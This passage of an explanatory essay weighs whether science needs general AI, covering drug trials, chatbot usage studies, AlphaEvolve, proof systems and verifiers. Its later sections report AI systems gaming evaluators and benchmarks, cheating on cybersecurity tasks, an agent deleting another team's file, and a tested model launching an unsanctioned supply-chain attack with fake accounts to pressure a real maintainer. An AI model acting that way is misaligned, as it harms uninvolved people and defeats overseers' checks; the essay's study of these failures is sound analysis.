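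A better reply is that AI could increase the number of new drugs even if each one still took years. If ten times as many good candidates entered trials, ten times as many drugs could eventually come out. AI could also raise the share of candidates that succeed. But running more trials would take more patients, doctors and money. Rentosertib's trial needs 47 hospitals and clinics to recruit its 320 patients.

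Delaying AGI can delay cures even if trials are slow. If every cure arrives six years after AGI, postponing AGI by a year delays every cure by a year. The delay does less harm if people use the time to expand laboratories and trials, or if narrow systems find some of the same cures first.

### More papers on fewer subjects

AI may also change which questions scientists ask. Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues examined about 41 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics was about 5% narrower in research that used AI, and the researchers who built on that research engaged with one another's work 22% less. This is probably because AI draws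 scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

Some of the difference in output probably arises because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is small, and most of the papers used older forms of machine learning, so it may not apply to today's general-purpose models. The finding is also a reason for caution about narrow systems, because Hassabis's conditions for a suitable problem include plenty of data and a clear objective. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect in its field, where Hill and Stein found that research shifted towards proteins whose structures nobody had determined.

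General-purpose models might help scientists connect distant fields. The physicist Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes using Anthropic's model Claude to build a set of tools for exact calculations. Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields, which supports Hassabis's hope that general systems will combine subjects. However, many of the connections were correct but uninteresting at first, and Schwartz had to ask experts in those fields which questions mattered.

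### How much AI use is scientific?

Science is a small part of what people do with chatbots. According to AINews' *ChatGPT and Claude usage studies reveal shifting AI adoption patterns*, science-related tasks rose from about 6% to 8% of Claude conversations in the period covered by Anthropic's September 2025 usage report, and some of those were probably homework. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that software development accounted for more than a third of use. A small share can still matter a great deal, since one good discovery is worth more than many routine conversations, but a company's total usage is not evidence that it is speeding up science.

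Two studies from November 2026 show what researchers use chatbots for. For Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues classified 207,049 research sessions from August and September and estimated how researchers spend their time. The figures below compare the sessions with those estimates, and come from 박정환's summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

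| Research task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

In a separate survey of 528 scientists, most of them in the life and health sciences, respondents ranked ideas first and gathering data second in importance to their results. These are the two tasks in the table for which researchers use Claude less than the time they spend on them would suggest. Gathering data often means physical work, and researchers hardly use Claude for that. Some researchers prefer to come up with their own ideas, while others may develop ideas during sessions classified as something else.

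Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but computer science accounts for 32.7% of research sessions on Claude Code. AI and machine learning alone account for 15.2% of sessions but only 1.2% of researchers. Chemistry and medicine have a smaller share of sessions than of researchers. So far, Claude seems to be helping AI research more than the medical research that features in the industry's promises. However, the data cover only personal subscriptions, and the classifier identified the right task in only 69% of 5,000 artificial test transcripts.

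Hermle and his colleagues also estimated that current AI could roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could multiply it by as much as 15 or 16. They present these figures as scenarios rather than forecasts. In fields that depend on experiments, the physical steps would limit the gain. If 30% of the work in a field is physical and AI cannot speed it up, research can become at most about 3.3 times faster, even if everything else takes no time.

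OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to suggest directions for research, but usually supplied the specific question themselves. They asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of requests. Of the survey respondents, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all had signed up for a ChatGPT plan designed for researchers and were likely to be enthusiasts.

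### Who expects a Nobel-level discovery?

People who build AI expect much more from it than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

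The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff may know more, because they use AI heavily and some have seen models before release. Among them, 59% said AI had cut a work task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of other Americans who used it in their jobs. But they also have a financial interest in the company's success, and people who doubt that AI will achieve much are less likely to work there. Neither group's answers show what AI will do. Even if a system became capable of a great discovery, treatments based on it could take much longer to reach patients.

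Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made a more precise prediction in May 2026, that AI would help people make a Nobel Prize-winning discovery within a year, according to AInauten News' *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* (2026). AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, which need no laboratory, but mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Even if Clark is right, it may take years to find out. The prize for AlphaFold 2 came four years after its success at CASP, which was unusually quick.

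## Whether scientific discovery needs general systems

AlphaFold solved a famous problem without general knowledge or any freedom to act, while Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in ten years depends on a general agent. AlphaFold's success does not rule out that forecast, because some kinds of discovery may need general systems and others may not. The theoretical dispute is mostly about agency, but there is now also considerable practical evidence about generality, much of it from DeepMind.

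### Agents against tools

Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools, partly because they are faster. If a person has to approve everything an AI system proposes, and the approvals take up half the total time, even an infinitely fast system can only double the pace of the work. Companies and armies therefore have a strong incentive to let the system act without approval.

His other reason, which matters more for science, is that he argues a system that can choose what to do will also be better at finding things out. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works. If she has to plan all her tests in advance, she must test almost every dose to be sure of the answer. But she can finish in about ten tests if she chooses each one after seeing the last result, because she can start in the middle and rule out half the remaining doses each time. An AI system that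 chooses which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next should benefit in the same way.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, which would make it a tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to leave things alone. The proof also does not show how large the agent's advantage is, and people worried about safety might willingly give up a small one.

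The usual reply is that a well-posed problem can be solved without an agent. AlphaFold performs the same task for every protein, and it learned from existing data, so it didn't have to choose experiments. Large models also get most of their ability from learning to predict fixed datasets, and an agent built on such a model inherits that ability.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Gwern counts even attention as a kind of action. Attention is how a network such as AlphaFold 2 gives more weight to the most useful parts of its input. The chemist's strategy would fit in a few lines of code. Neither involves a system pursuing its own goals in the world. Gwern's argument is most convincing for problems that take many steps, each depending on the result of the last. Since Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023, DeepMind has built several science systems that work this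 way.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May of that year, searches for better computer programs. *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that describes it, calls it a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is a program that gives any proposed solution a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps, in a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection:

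1. It picks some of the best programs found so far.
2. Gemini rewrites parts of them. A fast version of the model, Flash, supplies many ideas, and a stronger one, Pro, supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The new programs join the collection, and the high scorers are more likely to be picked next time.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used in most AI calculations. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications to multiply two four-by-four grids. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the formulas. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of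 them and improved on it in about a fifth.

AlphaEvolve uses a general-purpose model inside a narrow system. Gemini can suggest changes to a program for almost any subject, so DeepMind did not need to train a new network for each problem, as it did for AlphaFold. But people have to write the evaluator, which defines what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve found loopholes in some early evaluators.

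The method does not seem to require the most advanced models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and reports that models anyone can download performed well for their cost. A ban on the largest general-purpose models might therefore prevent less of this kind of discovery than AlphaEvolve's success suggests.

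### Making Gemini cheaper to train

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. Google Cloud gives these figures:

| Where Google used it | What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The way Google assigns jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing recovered, on average |
| Gemini training | One frequently used calculation | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
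| AI chips | An arithmetic circuit | A more efficient design (no figure given) |

The data-centre gain came from machines that had run out of one resource, such as memory, while their processors sat idle. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that AlphaEvolve's solution was short enough for engineers to read and debug. It also reports that Google's chip designers checked the new circuit design, which removed unnecessary bits, before adding it to a forthcoming chip.

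Making the calculation 23% faster cut total training time by 1%, so the calculation must have taken up only about 5% of that time to begin with. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%. A saving of 0.7% is more impressive at Google's scale, since it would be equivalent to adding 7,000 machines to a fleet of a million.

These gains are modest, but they make it harder to treat science and the AGI race as separate activities. AlphaEvolve found a better way to multiply matrices, but it also made Gemini, the model it uses to generate ideas, cheaper to train. AlphaFold has no comparable effect on general AI. An official who wanted to exempt scientific systems from a limit on AGI would have to decide whether the exemption covered AlphaEvolve. According to Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, any Google Cloud customer can now use AlphaEvolve, so other companies can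 look for similar savings.

### The AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes hypotheses. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and several agents work on it, all based on Gemini but given different instructions. One reads the literature and suggests hypotheses. Another looks for errors and checks whether each idea is new. A third compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and rates them the way chess players are rated. A fourth combines and rewrites the best ones, and a fifth looks for recurring criticisms and passes them back to the others.

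AlphaEvolve has an evaluator outside Gemini, but the co-scientist uses Gemini to rate hypotheses that Gemini itself generated. Scientists have to test a highly rated hypothesis in the laboratory to find out whether it is true, and Google worked with outside researchers on three such tests.

In the first, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. In the second, it suggested new drug targets for liver scarring, and researchers got promising results in small clumps of human liver tissue. Both results are encouraging but early.

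The third test was closer to the blind competition that AlphaFold won. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out how a family of DNA fragments spreads between different species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. They gave the co-scientist the question, and within two days its top hypothesis was the right one, that the fragments use tails from various viruses to get into new hosts. The test was not fully blind, because an earlier paper by the same team, which the co-scientist could read, contained an important part of the answer. The co-scientist had put together published clues, which is still useful.

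Google's co-scientist is some of the best evidence that a general system can contribute hypotheses as well as predictions, but a human chose the goal each time. Google has not shown that the system's ideas were better than those a good biologist would have produced from the same papers in the same two days.

### Two years at the Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics allows a much cleaner comparison. DeepMind entered problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, two years running. In 2024 it used two specialised systems, and in 2025 a version of its general-purpose model. Its announcements give these results:

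| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Standard | Silver, one point below gold | Gold |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours per session |
| How it received the problems | People translated them into a formal language | In their original wording |
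| Who marked the answers | Two mathematicians, using the contest's rules | The contest's official markers |

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned much as AlphaZero did, by attempting proofs and training on the ones that succeeded. Too few problems were written in Lean for it to practise on, so DeepMind used Gemini to translate about a million from ordinary mathematical language. During the contest, AlphaProof also made up variations of each problem and practised on those. AlphaGeometry 2, which solved its problem in 19 seconds, combines a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw with a program that works out everything that follows from them.

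Deep Think works in ordinary language, exploring several lines of reasoning at once and combining them before it answers. It was a general-purpose model, but DeepMind had trained this version on difficult mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

The problems were different each year, so the seven-point improvement is not an exact measure. The difference in time is better evidence, as is the fact that nobody had to translate anything for Deep Think. The specialised systems kept one advantage, which is that Lean guarantees a proof is correct, whereas a person has to read Deep Think's answers and could miss a mistake.

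### General models with a proof checker

DeepMind then combined the two approaches in AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). Gemini writes a proof in Lean and can leave gaps to fill in later. Lean reports any errors, and Gemini keeps revising the proof until no gaps remain. The full version can also ask AlphaProof to fill a gap. It keeps a collection of partial proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs, and a cheaper Gemini model ranks them.

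The researchers tried the full version on 353 open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine of them for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *Science* published the work in October 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*.

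The researchers then gave the nine Erdős problems to a basic version that had only Gemini and Lean. It solved all nine, although the hardest cost more, so specialised training was not essential to any of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift "from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". But they tested the basic version only on problems that the full one had already solved, so it might well have missed some of them in a first search with the same budget.

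Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, provide the most direct comparison between general and specialised systems. Their system, also from Google, uses only general-purpose models. It breaks a theorem into smaller statements called lemmas, proves them separately and saves each finished lemma so that other parts of the proof can use it. They compared several systems on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a very difficult contest for North American undergraduates, and on 60 Olympiad-style problems written in Lean:

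| System | Putnam problems solved | Share of Olympiad-style problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing whole proofs without feedback | 0 of 12 | Under 10% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised for Lean | 0 of 12 | About 5% |
| Aristotle, which has specialised components | 9 of 12 | 48% |
| LEAP, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 12 | 70% |

Gemini solved no Putnam problems in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them once it could see its errors, revise its work and divide a problem into parts. This is good evidence for Gwern's claim that acting makes a system more capable. It is not quite a fair comparison of general and specialised models, because Goedel-Prover, the specialised model, did not get the same feedback and is small enough for anyone to download and run. A system that used both Goedel-Prover and Gemini in a loop solved four Putnam problems.

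LEAP and AlphaProof Nexus are very restricted agents, because almost all they can do is edit a proof and read the error messages. Someone who fears agents because they act in the world might accept one that only edits a proof file.

Despite these successes, AlphaProof Nexus failed on about 97% of the Erdős problems. In some failed attempts it moved the whole difficulty into a lemma that restated the original problem, and in others it relied on supposedly published theorems that did not exist. The conjectures about number sequences were probably easier. *OEIS Open* (2026) found that the encyclopedia's entries for 47% of them listed no references or links, so few people may have worked on those conjectures.

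Companies announce successes and rarely mention failures, so Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. Five AI models tried every problem, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. General-purpose models could make real discoveries on their own by then, but not reliably.

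### The Riemann hypothesis and after

Progress in autumn 2026 was much faster than most people expected. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof.

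The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. The people who maintain Lean and its main library checked the proof within a day. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, so it is very unlikely that a bug in Lean let an error through.

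MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months. The result shows what a general-purpose model can do with an expert, but leaves open how much the model could have done alone. According to Torres, Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on large parts of two major areas of modern mathematics. A system that knew only one of them would probably not have found the proof, which supports Hassabis's hope that general systems will combine distant fields.

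DeepMind's latest result was also a collaboration. On 2 December it released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where a number can factorise in more than one way. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. Adding the square root of −5 to the system gives 6 two factorisations, 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of those factors breaks down further. Each such system has a class group, a collection of elements that measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

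In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted various averages for these groups. One is the average number of elements that return to the starting point when combined with themselves five times. Each group has 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5 such elements, and they predicted an average of exactly 2 across all the systems built from square roots of negative numbers. The average would be 2 if, for example, three-quarters of the groups had one such element and a quarter had five.

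Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the matching statement for 3 in 1971, but for 5 nobody could even show that the average was finite. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains that the average is finite only if the total for all systems up to size X grows no faster than X, while the best limit anyone had proved, from 2000, grew slightly faster than X^(5/4). When X is a trillion, such a limit is already about 1,000 times too loose.

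DeepMind's claimed proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture is 191 pages long. DeepMind reports that it has checked the main theorem in Lean, but it had not released the Lean code by 3 December, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Cogentic, a system of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who also used Aletheia 2, another of DeepMind's mathematical agents. Its predecessor, Aletheia, was built on Deep Think and solved an Erdős problem on its own in 2025. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that other agents later turned the paper containing that solution into 8,513 lines of checked Lean.

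Cogentic does not always need a guide. A week earlier, Google released six papers that Cogentic had produced from the problem statements alone (杨, 2026, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*). One gives the first improvement in 34 years to the proven bound on the time a method that uses random choices needs to factor large numbers. The result is of purely theoretical interest, because the algorithms people use are still much faster in practice.

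People posed all of these problems, and Hassabis considers posing problems the hardest part of science. But it may not always require general intelligence. One of the conjectures AlphaProof Nexus proved came from Graffiti, a program that was generating conjectures about networks in 1996. The conjecture was much less important than Riemann's, but it was interesting enough to stay open for 30 years.

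### Genes, weather and proteins

Specialised models still lead at predicting measurements, as opposed to constructing arguments. AlphaGenome, which DeepMind announced in June 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of properties, such as how active each gene will be in a particular type of cell. A biologist can change one letter and compare the predictions before and after to see what a mutation might do. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best other model on 24 of 26 tasks that involved predicting the effects of mutations. Most of those other models did only one kind of task, so AlphaGenome is fairly general within genetics, although it can do nothing outside it.

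Weather forecasting has followed a similar path. DeepMind trained its GenCast model on four decades of past weather, and in 2024 reported that it was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. GenCast can produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips, whereas the European system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, needs hours on a supercomputer. DeepMind released a faster successor, WeatherNext 2, in November 2025. The European forecasting centre now runs its own specialised AI model.

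DeepMind says AlphaFold 3 improved predictions of how proteins bind to other kinds of molecule by at least 50% over earlier methods. The company has since broken up its dedicated AlphaFold team, but Isomorphic Labs is still developing specialised models.

None of these tests included a general-purpose model, so they do not show how far behind one would be, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap. Proofs and programs are text, so a model trained on most of the internet has seen many of them, but it has seen very little raw data about air pressure or gene activity. A general model can also make thousands of attempts at a proof, because a proof checker gives an answer within seconds at almost no cost. Checking a prediction takes longer in weather forecasting and biology, where researchers have to wait for the weather or run an experiment.

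A general agent can also use a specialised model as a tool, much as Gemini uses AlphaProof. It might read about a disease, use AlphaGenome to predict which mutations matter and write up the results. The general agent would save a biologist time, but the accuracy of the predictions would still come from AlphaGenome.

General systems could catch up with specialised ones. Specialised systems led in formal mathematics in 2024, and two years later a general model with a simple loop could match them. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding.

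### The answer by field

| Field | What now works best | What people still supply | Likely loss without general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | General-purpose models with a proof checker | Most of the questions, and guidance on some of the hardest | Very large |
| Algorithms and chip design | General-purpose models with an evaluator | The problem and the scoring | Large, though smaller models could recover some of it |
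| Hypotheses in biology | Too early to say | The goal and the experiments | Uncertain |
| Gene activity and protein structure | Specialised models | The question and the experiments | Small for predictions, larger for the work around them |
| Weather | Specialised models | The observations | Small |

These losses depend on what a policy forbids. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of Gemini, whatever its purpose. Aguirre's rule against highly autonomous general systems might let mathematicians keep a general model that could only edit proofs, as long as its owner never gave it more freedom.

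None of the general systems in the table is AGI by Hassabis's definition, so their success is only indirect evidence that science needs AGI. Most of that success is also in subjects where a delay would cause few deaths. The argument that slowing down would kill patients depends on biology and medicine, where narrow systems have done the most so far and the evidence that general systems are needed is weakest.

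## Whether checkable results make a system safer

General-purpose models have made their clearest discoveries in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. These checks prevent only some kinds of harm. They are good at catching wrong answers that somebody might rely on, but they often miss unwanted actions that the system takes on the way to its goal. They also can't stop people from misusing a correct result. If checks did make the system safe, people could have much of the benefit of general AI with little of the danger.

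### Why AlphaFold poses little danger by itself

AlphaFold's training score depended only on how well its predictions matched known answers, as in Bengio's design for Scientist AI. What people later did with the predictions did not affect the score, so training did not reward the network for influencing people. When AlphaFold runs, it returns a prediction, and nothing else happens until a person decides to use it.

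AlphaFold makes mistakes. A chemist who trusts a bad structure might spend months designing molecules to fit a pocket that the protein does not have, and would discover the error when the molecules failed to bind. Few structural biologists trust the predictions enough to skip experiments, according to Hill and Stein's survey, so most serious errors are probably found before they do much damage.

We can see how much AlphaFold's narrowness, its lack of agency and the experimental check each contribute to safety by imagining them removed one at a time.

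Nobody has tested most of AlphaFold's 200 million predictions. More errors go uncorrected among the untested ones, but the lack of testing doesn't make the network more likely to escape human control.

Suppose AlphaFold could run a robot laboratory and choose which proteins to test, with the goal of raising its average accuracy. It might pick only easy proteins, which would improve the score but teach biologists very little. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the system's designers wanted. The system could also use up expensive chemicals. But it would have no information about people, money or computer networks, so it could not plan to deceive the laboratory's managers.

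A general model that only predicts text is trained on text about deception and hacking, so it could describe a harmful plan, but a person or another program would have to carry it out.

AlphaFold therefore carries little risk of misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. The main reasons are that it is narrow and takes no actions, and either property would help a good deal on its own. Checking its results mostly protects biologists from errors. This conclusion is based on how AlphaFold works, not on an experiment, but it is hard to see how a program that can only return coordinates would take over anything.

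### What a verifier can guarantee

A verifier is the program, measurement or person that checks a result. Even a very accurate verifier can accept more wrong answers than right ones, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a system searches one million molecules, ten of which would work as a drug. The verifier passes all ten, but it also wrongly passes one bad molecule in every 10,000. There are 999,990 bad molecules, so:

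bad molecules that pass = 999,990 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 100

share of passes that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

The verifier correctly rejects 99.99% of the bad molecules, yet about 91% of the molecules it passes are bad, because good molecules are so rare. If 1,000 of the million molecules worked instead of ten, about 91% of those the same verifier passed would be good. In the table, the number of good molecules stays at ten and the verifier changes.

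| Chance of passing a bad molecule | Bad molecules that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 | 91% |
| Two independent checks, each 1 in 10,000 | About 0.01 | 99.9% |

A list that is 9% right is still very useful to a chemist, who now has 110 molecules to test instead of a million. It is dangerous only if somebody treats a pass as proof and gives the molecule to patients.

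The last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, the second will pass the same bad molecules as the first.

The example also assumes that the verifier's error rate stays the same throughout the search, but a powerful search can raise it. If one of AlphaEvolve's programs scores highly because of a flaw in the evaluator, many of the programs AlphaEvolve makes from it will score highly for the same reason. If 10,000 of the million candidates descended from one such program and all of them passed, only about 0.1% of passes would be real. A verifier may therefore have a much higher error rate on candidates selected for passing it than on random ones.

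A proof checker such as Lean nearly removes this kind of error, but it cannot check whether the theorem expresses what its author meant. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. Someone who forgot this could state a theorem about differences and get a valid proof of a claim they didn't intend.

A person has to read the statement to catch such a mistake. Reading it is usually much easier than reading the proof, and mathematicians can reuse statements that others have examined, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

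### Science systems that fooled their evaluators

AlphaEvolve has exploited flawed verifiers in real research. Terence Tao and three other mathematicians tried it on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Sometimes it found a loophole in how they had set up a problem instead of a real solution, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

One kind of loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at all those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A search that tries enough functions may well find one like this without understanding that it is cheating.

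Other loopholes arose because cheap language models in the set-up gave unreliable answers. The four mathematicians concluded that the choice of verifier strongly affects the quality of the results. They found these problems by examining AlphaEvolve's output, which is easier to do in mathematics than in most subjects.

Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, did not find its problem in time. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses general-purpose models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim that the new kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones.

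People who tried the system soon disagreed. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to a news story in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, said that Sakana's code contained a subtle error and that getting wildly different results from two benchmark runs should have made the company stop and think. Sakana admitted the same week that its system had found a way to cheat. The system could also exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks, according to a company statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Sakana made its evaluation more robust and apologised.

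The damage was an embarrassing correction for Sakana. Outsiders found the error within days because they could time the kernels themselves. Having a checkable result therefore helped, but only once someone other than Sakana checked it.

Such flaws are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks that test agents working at a computer's command line. Given only the task descriptions, leading models could cheat on 323 of the tasks (16%). To repair the verifiers, Zhong and colleagues propose a loop in which a "hacker" looks for exploits and a "fixer" closes them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes another safeguard, holding back some realistic tasks to test whether an agent's apparent improvements carry over to them.

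Verifiers matter even more when developers use them for training. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model trained with a flawed verifier learns to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A checkable outcome can therefore make a general system less safe if the check is bad and the developer trusts it.

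### What general agents did in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The outcome was easy to check because a flag is either right or wrong.

In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported in October that the attack caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

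AISI had given the model internet access and ran it without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI's *Incident Report* calls such conditions "deliberately permissive" and explains that they help the institute find out what a model can do. Ordinary users would not have had the same set-up.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary the model used to track its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue, while another program made up the responses so that nothing reached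 the real internet. In separate trials, they asked the model about the maintainer directly.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions in its summary, it continued the attack in every trial. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section with an order not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. A model might obey such an order more reliably in the user's instructions, where it would normally appear. Even so, a simple misunderstanding cannot explain these results.

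The problem affects several models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected a test. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attacked more often than its predecessors.

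The verifier in a capture-the-flag exercise checks whether a model found the correct flag, not how it got there, so a pass can hide cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every attempt audited individually. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Strict instructions substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

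Cheating also happens in more ordinary work. The startup Gray Swan tested 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Its definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. A program that measured only the free space would have passed the agent.

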